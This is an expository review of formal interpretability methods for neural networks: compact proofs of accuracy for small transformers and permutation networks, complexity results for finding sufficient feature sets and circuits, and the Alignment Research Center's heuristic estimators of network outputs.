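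An interpretation always leaves some of the network unexplained. Ordinary circuit tests set the unexplained parts to zero or to their average activation. Gross and colleagues instead set them to the values that reduce accuracy the most, which they call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer 3 points above the next-highest answer, and the unexplained part can move each score by up to 1. The right answer still leads by at least 1, so the network certainly chooses it. If the unexplained part can move each score by up to 2, the lead could fall to −1, and the proof has to count the input as wrong even if the network gets it right.

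### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all for comparison. The transformers have one attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

In these networks, the attention head first divides its attention among the four numbers, giving more to larger ones. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, raising each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number receives. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

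If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, then 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s together get 47%. Full attention would raise a number's score by about 21.7 compared with the others, so 40's score leads by only about 1.5. If the other three numbers are all 38, the lead is about 13. These figures are averages over the 151 networks.

The direct path adds values with a magnitude of about 2.5 to the scores. A proof that used only this magnitude would have to allow for a change of 5 in the lead, so it could certify the second sequence but not the first. Worst-case proofs therefore tend to fail when the lead is small, including on many sequences that the network gets right.

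### What each proof takes from the interpretation

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 checking programs that use the interpretation to different degrees. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Main facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | None |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | The head and the direct path add up, and order hardly matters |
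| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | Small numbers get little attention, and the direct path has little effect |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size |

The cubic proof is so called because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64). It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because, if we ignore order, the right answer beats a given wrong answer exactly when a sum with one term per position is positive. Let the largest number contribute m, the last number l, and the other two a and b. If m + l + 2a and m + l + 2b are both positive, so is their average, m + l + a + b. Checking (5, 40, 5, 30) and (12, 40, 12, 30) therefore also covers (5, 40, 12, 30). The proof deals with order by assuming the worst arrangement.

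This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the reduction is greater for longer sequences. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, but by the formula, the computation for the cubic proof would increase only 25-fold.

To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proof groups all numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the worst about what the head copies from them. It also replaces the direct path's effect with its worst value over all possible last numbers. The resulting bound is valid for any network, but it is useful only if small numbers get little attention and the direct path has little effect.

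The bound also depends on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y and another contributes z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum is z, so it is never below 0. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 and −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. Moving the second part's average over z, which is ½ − 10y, into the first part fixes this. The minimums become ½ and −½, which add up to the correct limit of 0. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

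The cubic proof accounts for most of the reduction in computation, though it uses the least understanding of the model. It relies mainly on the architecture and on the fact that token order doesn't matter. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the accuracy bound by 25 percentage points. This tradeoff could be better in a larger model, because the extra reduction grows roughly in proportion to vocabulary size, and language models often have tens of thousands of tokens.

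### Small errors that compound

The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. The product is almost entirely a single pattern that gives each number one score based on its size, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Gross told Filan that replacing the product with this pattern alone probably makes the network slightly better, so the rest is noise, but a proof still has to show that the noise is harmless.

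One can do so by multiplying out the four matrices and looking at the result. The shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication, so they would approximate each matrix separately and bound the approximation errors. These errors are small, but the proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption made the bound on the combined error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

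Random numbers behave in a similar way. If we add 32 numbers that are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum is typically about 0.57 in size, but it can be as large as 3.2. The worst case is √32, or about 5.7, times the typical case. Multiplying four matrices with inner dimensions of 32, as here, involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case is (√32)³, or about 181, times the typical one. The corrected bound on merged neurons grows from layer to layer for the same reason.

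A poor method of bounding leftovers can by itself make a proof's bound too low to be useful. For the direct path, one standard method gave a lower bound of 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better method raised this to 63.3% by tracking only the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score does not change which is highest.

Researchers could also fine-tune the network to suppress noise before attempting a proof, and Gross told Filan about projects that do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper on the approach by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. Fine-tuning is harder when the noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, because removing the noise would damage those other functions.

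In that case, a proof may need to show that many directions in activation space barely overlap. Random directions in a large space almost always meet this condition, but checking every pair among 50,000 directions takes about 1.25 billion comparisons. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically so that a formula gives an upper limit on their overlap. In a paper with colleagues, he also suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

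### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. In its main task, a network with one hidden layer receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as combining them. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

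Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that the neurons detect sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to position 3. Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier studies had missed.

In the simplest circuit they describe, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a rearrangement moves these vectors onto one another, just as the rearrangement moves the five objects. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, 25 in all, and also a fixed vector a. Let p₁ to p₅ be the inner products of a with the five vectors. For a candidate answer z, let w be the rearrangement x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. With suitably scaled vectors, the formula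 that Wu and colleagues give for the circuit simplifies to

score of z = constant − Σⱼ ReLU(p_w(j) − pⱼ)

The sum is a penalty, and it is zero for the correct answer because every difference is zero. Any other w moves at least one of the p's into a place that held a smaller one, so every wrong answer gets a positive penalty if the five values differ. For example, if the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correct answer leads by at least 1.

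The lead doesn't depend on x and y, so one run of an idealised network establishes it for all 14,400 inputs. The checking program builds this idealised network from an interpretation that assigns each neuron its role. It then computes an upper bound on the difference between the idealised and real networks' scores for each input, and certifies the inputs where the lead is larger than that bound. A wrong interpretation can lower the resulting bound on accuracy but never raise it above the true accuracy.

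Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were right on every input. The mechanism-based check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and proved nothing for most of the others. The average bound across all 100 was 50.4%.

Many of the networks whose proofs failed did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had larger weights and a worse training loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore revealed real gaps in the explanation, even though all the networks had the properties that the two earlier studies reported.

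A checking program based on cosets gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues argue that the coset explanation isn't specific enough. For example, many different weights satisfy its condition for when a neuron's two inputs cancel, and some of them would make the network fail. They don't regard the 0% bound as a refutation, because their own program may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, so a proof may fail because of a flaw in the explanation or in how it was formalized.

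Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation cannot fit, the results still appeared to support it. Intervention was therefore only weak evidence for an explanation in this case, whereas a tight bound would have been strong evidence.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a fact the proof did not use. The common one needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

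### Addition as numerical integration

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP blocks, which are usually the hardest part to compress because they are nonlinear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a block in a transformer that adds two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Like the addition network described earlier, this transformer represents numbers by sines and cosines at a few frequencies k, written here as angles. Earlier work had found what the MLP block computes by trying every input, but had not explained how the block computes it.

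Yip and colleagues explain it with an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The angle φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c is correct. The network approximates the integral by adding up the areas of many thin rectangles under the curve, one for each neuron. A neuron's input weights determine its angle φ, and its output weights use an angle very close to 2φ, as the formula requires.

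This makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running the model on any inputs. The linear part of the curve can be handled exactly, and the remaining part has a slope of at most 2, so the height of a rectangle is off by at most twice the distance to the angle where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

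For the four frequencies in their main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is loose because it ignores that errors partly cancel when the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse next to it. Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to prove how much the errors cancel.

They also trained networks from 151 random seeds, and in 100 of these networks every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. These 100 networks gave 358 network-frequency pairs, and the actual error was below 0.1 in 82% of them. In those pairs, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

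The bound covers the error in approximating the integral, not the network's accuracy. This matters because the integral does not fully explain the network's outputs. For each frequency, it predicts scores proportional to |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)), which barely separate right from wrong answers when the first factor is near zero. A formula without the first factor explains 98% of the variance in the actual scores, compared with 86% for the formula with it. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps separate right from wrong answers when the first factor is near zero.

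### Building a proof from a trained dictionary

People designed each of these proofs by hand for a specific task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The same procedure would apply to any model with a crosscoder.

For each input, the proof uses the crosscoder to predict an output and then bounds how far the real network's output can be from that prediction. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of K. The error after the next layer is then at most Kε plus a new error, because applying that layer to the first reconstruction does not exactly produce the second. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the bound grows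 from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0, so it soon becomes useless.

Bounding the new error separately for every input would save no computation, so the proof has to treat features separately, because there are far fewer features than inputs. This is inexact because ReLU makes features interact. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron's activation is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2. The proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron on each input and counts the other features' contributions as error.

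The study tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature made up 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and a stronger penalty raised it to 80% with about 20% more error. When the study deleted everything except each neuron's dominant feature in one layer, a penalised crosscoder kept 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

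The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise describe extending compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

A method like this could make it easier to use AI systems as interpreters. Gross told Filan that it is hard to know how far to trust the labels that GPT-4 gave to neurons in an experiment by OpenAI. If an AI system instead supplies an interpretation to a sound checking program, false claims in the interpretation cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy. This protection depends on the program being sound, so if an AI system wrote the program too, someone would have to check the argument for its soundness, perhaps in a language such as Lean.

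### Whether short proofs and understanding go together

Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. The idea is that understanding a network lets us describe what it does more briefly, which shortens proofs, so a short, tight proof is a sign of understanding. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

An explanation has to compress the computation over all inputs, not the network itself. A sparse dictionary can contain more numbers than the network it describes and still shorten a proof, because few features are active on any one input. Some true observations about a network don't compress its computation. The permutation networks do contain the coset pattern, but nobody has yet obtained a useful bound from it.

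Even an explanation that compresses the computation shortens a proof only if bounding what it leaves out takes little computation. The single pattern behind the attention scores describes them almost perfectly, yet the shortest proofs based on it fail. Gross and colleagues also know that the head copies numbers, but they could not prove it with less computation than multiplying out the matrices involved. They suggest that this is partly because they don't understand how the matrices produce the copying.

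To test whether shorter proofs reflect more understanding, they counted the free parameters that each proof leaves to be filled in by observation. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each possible output on each possible input. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic one 2¹³. Across all their proofs, shorter ones tended to leave fewer. But among the proofs in their main results, most of the difference is between brute force and everything else, so this is weak evidence about finer degrees of understanding.

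Comparing proofs of the same length gives more convincing evidence. Proofs that relied on the single pattern gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to it. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

The inference from a short, tight proof to understanding is the weakest step. A proof can be short because of the model's architecture. For example, checking that a ReLU network has no negative weights proves that it is monotone, but reveals almost nothing about what it learned. And since the time spent finding a proof doesn't count toward its length, a computer could search for a long string of numbers that makes the check succeed, even if no one can interpret it.

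Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning roughly that nobody can do it without understanding the network. Such a proof plausibly must exploit some regularity in the network, but the regularity may take a form people can't follow, and then someone still has to extract an explanation from the proof.

### Accuracy of the network and accuracy of the explanation

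A proven bound on a network's accuracy can hold even if the interpretation behind it is partly false. For example, if the direct path does nothing according to an interpretation, but the proof allows for the worst the path could do, the bound is still valid if the path does a little. Even a perfectly tight bound doesn't describe what the network does on inputs it gets wrong. If the network is right on 60% of inputs, a proof of exactly 60% accuracy leaves the other 40% unexplained.

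Changing what the proof scores can give a guarantee about the explanation. The general theorem that Gross and colleagues aim for allows any score, so a proof could bound how often the network's output matches the explanation's output rather than how often it matches the right answer. The error rate ε of an interpretation, which Palumbo and colleagues measured on samples, would then have a proven bound. The proof would also cover the network's mistakes, as long as the explanation predicts them.

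The permutation proofs already provide part of this. On every certified input, the idealised network's lead is larger than the difference between the two networks' scores, so both give the same answer. A bound of 95% therefore also proves that the explanation and the network agree on at least 95% of inputs. The crosscoder proof would provide some evidence about the intermediate steps, because it bounds the distance between the network's activations and their reconstruction at every layer. So far, those bounds are too loose to be informative across the whole model.

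## The cost of exact guarantees, and estimates in their place

Each compact proof depended on a shortcut that people found by studying one kind of network. A general procedure that produced exact guarantees for any network would save that work, but for many explanations it would take too long on some networks. The running time depends on what the explanation has to guarantee. Explaining every output sometimes takes less computation than explaining one.

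### Easy and hard problems

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has such a proof. For a network with binary inputs, "does it ever output 1?" is in NP, because any input that produces a 1 proves that the answer is yes. "Does it always output 0?" is in coNP, because the same input proves that the answer is no.

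Both questions about networks are complete for their classes, meaning that each belongs to its class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula, and deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard NP-complete problem. (The transformer that Palumbo and colleagues studied solved 2-SAT, an easy special case of this problem.) Almost all computer scientists believe that problems complete for these classes have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

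The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of problems of deciding whether some choice works in every case, for example whether some set of ten features determines the output whatever values the other features take. The hardest of these problems are probably harder than any in NP or coNP, because even a correct choice is difficult to check.

### Sufficient sets for one input and for all inputs

The sufficient sets described so far are local, because fixing their features determines the output at one particular input. A globally sufficient set does this at every input. In the AND network, {x₁} and {x₂} are each locally sufficient at (0, 0), but only both features together are globally sufficient.

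*Local vs. Global Interpretability* compares how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists:

| Model with binary inputs | Set for one input | Set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear classifier, a feature's weight and current value determine how far changing that feature could move the sum towards the threshold. We can therefore explain a decision by ranking the features by this amount, as with neural additive models.

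No such ranking works for all inputs at once, because a feature's importance depends on what the other features add up to. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 6x₃ + x₄ is at least 8. x₄ could change the decision only if the other terms added up to exactly 7, which is impossible because their weights are all even. If the threshold is 7 instead, x₄ matters whenever the other terms add up to 6. As with additive classifiers, proving that a feature never matters means showing that no combination of numbers adds up to a given target, which is coNP-complete.

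For neural networks, checking a given set is coNP-complete in both the local and the global case. Finding the smallest set is harder in the local case because there can be so many candidates. If a network outputs the majority vote of 21 features and all of them are 1, any 11 features determine the output, so there are 352,716 minimal sets. These all have the same size, so each is a smallest set. In other networks the sizes differ, and a search may have to check a huge number of sets to find the smallest.

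There is only one minimal globally sufficient set, because if two sets S and T are both globally sufficient, the features they share are sufficient by themselves. Suppose two inputs x and y agree on those shared features, and a third input takes the features in S from x and all others from y. The third input agrees with x on S and with y on all of T, so it has the same output as both. Therefore, x and y have the same output.

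The unique minimal set consists of every feature that can change the output by itself at some input. A verifier can find this set by testing the features one at a time, in any order. For a decision tree, each test is easy because it only requires comparing pairs of leaves with different predictions.

This helps an auditor who wants to know whether a credit model ever uses an applicant's gender. For a network, this question is coNP-complete, so the auditor can answer it with one call to a verifier. Finding out whether gender belongs to any minimal explanation of one particular decision is harder, because it involves all the local minimal sets.

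### Proving that an input is unnecessary

The proof of uniqueness mixes two inputs to make a third, so it requires every combination of feature values to be possible. Real data seldom meets this condition. For example, no applicant is 20 years old with 30 years of work experience. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a minimal example in which only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are possible, and they require different outputs. Either feature alone is then sufficient, so the two minimal sufficient sets share no features. When a compact circuit describes the model and the possible inputs, finding a sufficient set within a size limit becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

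Simas studies when an engineer can remove an input, such as a sensor, from a fixed system without changing its decisions. Keeping every input is always safe, but proving that even one is unnecessary is coNP-complete for a system described by a circuit, even if every combination of inputs is possible and there are only two actions. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate the smallest number of inputs that preserves such a system's decisions.

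Tests on data can underestimate how many inputs are necessary. Simas examined a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations, 15 were necessary. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas also found a pair of inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

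The classifier has the structure of a decision tree, in which each leaf covers a box of inputs with a single prediction, so the audit could compare boxes instead of going through billions of inputs. Simas proves that other kinds of structure, including symmetries, can also let audits run in polynomial time if someone supplies the structure. Finding and verifying it takes additional work.

### Searching for circuits

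*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. It precisely defines many questions that researchers ask about circuits, such as which components are enough to produce a behaviour, and classifies their computational difficulty, finding many of them intractable.

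Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is hard even for a single input. Checking one candidate takes one run, but a network with 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets to choose from. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, checking a candidate is hard too. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when a certain formula is true. A circuit that always outputs 0 matches this network on all inputs only if the formula can never be true, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

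Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of the problems stay intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit that is nearly as small as possible. Their proofs cover three kinds of approximation. An additive approximation may exceed the smallest size by a fixed number of components, a multiplicative one may exceed it by a chosen percentage, and a probabilistic one may occasionally be wrong.

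A hard problem can still be practical to solve if the explosive growth in its running time depends only on a quantity that stays small. Problems whose growth can be confined to a chosen quantity in this way are called fixed-parameter tractable. Trying every subset of neurons meets this definition if the quantity is the total number of neurons, but it is impractical for a large network. Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit problems remain intractable even by this weaker standard when the quantity is a feature such as the network's depth.

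Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that algorithms can answer efficiently. For a single input, the binary search described earlier finds a quasi-minimal circuit, in which only one component has to be necessary, in about 20 runs for a network with a million neurons. They also translate some of the hard problems into other problems whose heuristics are better understood. Those heuristics often work well, but they don't guarantee a running time or the quality of the answer.

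### What hardness implies for a trained network

These results concern the worst-case networks of a given type, and a trained network may not be one of them. Verifiers regularly solve instances of coNP-complete problems. For example, Hadad and colleagues obtained verified circuits for small image models in minutes.

The worst case can be misleading for a linear classifier. Finding numbers that add up to a target is hard only if the numbers have many digits. If a classifier has 1,000 binary features whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the sum can take at most 255,001 values. A program can find which of these values are reachable in about 255 million steps, which takes seconds. It is therefore easy to determine whether a given feature ever matters to this model, although the general problem is coNP-complete.

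Training doesn't ensure that a network is an easy case, however. Integrated gradients satisfy their axioms on every network and usually take a few hundred gradient evaluations or fewer, but unless P = NP, the theorems rule out any method of finding circuits that is fast on every network and always returns the smallest circuit. They don't rule out proving that a particular circuit in a particular network is good enough.

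Exact proportions are even harder to compute. Suppose we fix some features, vary the others at random, and want the exact share of cases in which the output stays the same. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, computing this share is #P-complete for neural networks and even for linear classifiers. #P is a class of counting problems that most researchers believe to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ. The problem becomes easy if a small error is acceptable, because by Hoeffding's inequality, as shown earlier, 18,445 random samples are enough to estimate any such share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

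Sampling stops being useful when the share of failing inputs is tiny. If a network fails on one input in a billion, 18,445 samples will almost certainly contain no failures, and the tester learns only that failures are uncommon. Estimating such low rates requires some reasoning about the network itself.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a form of reasoning that resembles proof but produces best guesses. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, the default is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

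Suppose two neurons each fire on 10% of inputs. The default estimate is that they fire together on 0.1 · 0.1 = 1% of inputs. If we then calculate that signals from a shared earlier neuron give them a covariance of 0.04, the estimate rises to 0.01 + 0.04 = 5%. A proof from the two firing rates alone could show only that the answer is between 0% and 10%.

Presuming independence also avoids the problem small errors caused in the compact proofs, because it gives the typical size of the combined error instead of the largest possible size.

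Number theorists have long reasoned this way. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N. The two events are related, most obviously because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Correcting for all the known dependencies raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of these pairs, but the estimate is a good reason to expect it.

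The same default fails for x and x + 1. It predicts infinitely many such pairs of primes, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons why an estimate can be off. The primes might be unusually dense or sparse in some range, which a probability calculation can allow for. Or the estimate may leave out a relationship, in which case the calculated probabilities don't reflect the error.

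### Requirements for an estimator

Christiano and colleagues would like a program that does this reasoning systematically. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have, most of which have a rough counterpart among the attribution axioms:

| Property of the estimator | Closest attribution axiom |
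|---|---|
| The estimate of a constant is that constant | None |
| The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y | Linearity |
| A proof that X ≥ 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative | Implementation invariance |
| An irrelevant argument changes nothing | Dummy |
| Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing | Symmetry |
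| Without a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates | None |

Respect for proofs (third row), together with linearity, means that two quantities get the same estimate once someone supplies a proof that they are equal. Similarly, implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores.

The lists are similar because neither group of researchers had right answers to compare with. Sundararajan and colleagues had no correct attributions, and an estimator is most useful for quantities that nobody can calculate. In both cases, researchers can still require the answers to be consistent with each other.

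Consistency excludes some estimators that look reasonable. For example, an estimator that returns the midpoint of the best proved lower and upper bounds for a quantity respects proofs but violates linearity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of ½. Exactly one of them must be 1, so the estimator gives 1 for their sum, but the four separate estimates add up to 2.

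Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. For attribution, by contrast, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the standard axioms. The estimator properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are also informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Until someone does, it isn't possible to prove that a suitable estimator exists or that none can exist.

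They left out another attractive property, that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because they did not expect any estimator to have it. Suppose the two neurons fire together on exactly 1% of inputs, because one shared signal adds 0.04 to their covariance and another subtracts 0.04. The default estimate of 1% is right by luck. Someone who notices only the first signal revises the estimate to 5%, and it stays wrong until someone notices the second.

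In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argued that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. If one can predict from the available arguments that the estimate will rise from 1% to 5%, it should already be 5%. They call one version of this property iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. It can be hard even to tell whether a given estimator has this property.

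### Estimating outputs from weights

Christiano, Neyman and Xu did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The center later adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* states the conjecture behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the network, that allows an estimator to match sampling.

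The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term the center has not formally defined. In practice, this means the estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. The explanation is meant for the estimator and may be as incomprehensible to people as the network. Even if the conjecture is true, such an explanation wouldn't count as a global explanation under the definition given at the start, which requires low complexity.

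A small network shows how this estimation works. Suppose the input x follows a standard normal distribution and the network computes ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1). To estimate its average output without running it, we work forwards from the input. The two inner neurons each have an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If we assume they are independent, their sum has an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. If we also treat the sum as normally distributed, we get an estimate of 0.24 for the network's average output.

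The weights show that one inner neuron is always off when the other is on. This gives them a covariance of −0.16, which lowers the variance of the sum to 0.36 and the estimate to 0.15. The true average is 0.17. The remaining error comes from treating the sum as normally distributed. The sum equals |x|, which has a lopsided distribution.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this procedure with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the averages of its neurons, the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K.

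They proved that, for random networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinearities, the average squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. When the target error is small enough, the best version of the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof also helped in designing the algorithm by showing that the basic idea needed two corrections. Without them, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider.

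The experiments used random ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons measure computation by the number of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

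The advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. When the true probability is below 1 in 5,695, that many samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero. At 1 in 570,000, the estimates from the weights still had a typical error of less than 30%. In the center's earlier experiments, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods with access to a network's internals also beat naive sampling.

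All the 2026 results are for untrained networks with random weights. Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 equally often, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Every pair of neurons is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only averages and covariances estimates the average product of all three as 0, although the product is always 1. Tracking third-order cumulants would correct this estimate, but a trained network could have similar relationships among dozens of neurons, and there are far too many combinations to track. The center hopes that an explanation could identify which combinations matter.

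So far it has made only partial progress. In 2025 it reported work on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved even this case. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

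### An estimate without an error bound

One objection is that a best guess with no limit on its error isn't a guarantee. *Competing with sampling* gives an example that shows how large the error can be. A detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three rates, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

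A researcher at the Alignment Research Center concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". He replies that when an estimate is badly wrong, there must be a structural reason, which someone can give to the estimator as a further argument. This is plausible for the three conditions, since a detector whose conditions always coincide presumably has some shared component that causes this. The general claim remains a conjecture, and the same researcher says that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator has to use such structure.

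A second reply is to give up certainty about the individual network. Wu and colleagues proved a bound on the error for random networks, averaged over all the weights a network might have received. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. This is a guarantee about a method, comparable to a statistical bound. It doesn't identify the networks with large errors, so it can't serve as a certificate for any particular network.

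The center hopes to prove something similar for trained networks, with the average taken over the random choices made during training. A second program would monitor the training and build up the explanation as the network learns, because the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of them could recover the structure.

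An explanation built in this way would have to be taken on trust, because the center's estimator has no way of checking it. A false explanation could therefore make a dangerous network look safe, whereas a compact proof stays valid even if its interpretation is false. *Competing with sampling* defends this choice by pointing out that some facts have no short proof. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and kept an unusually unlucky one, the program that observed the training could report this but couldn't demonstrate it. The center estimates that requiring checkable explanations would multiply the permitted running time by the number of parameters, or by a billion for a billion-parameter model.
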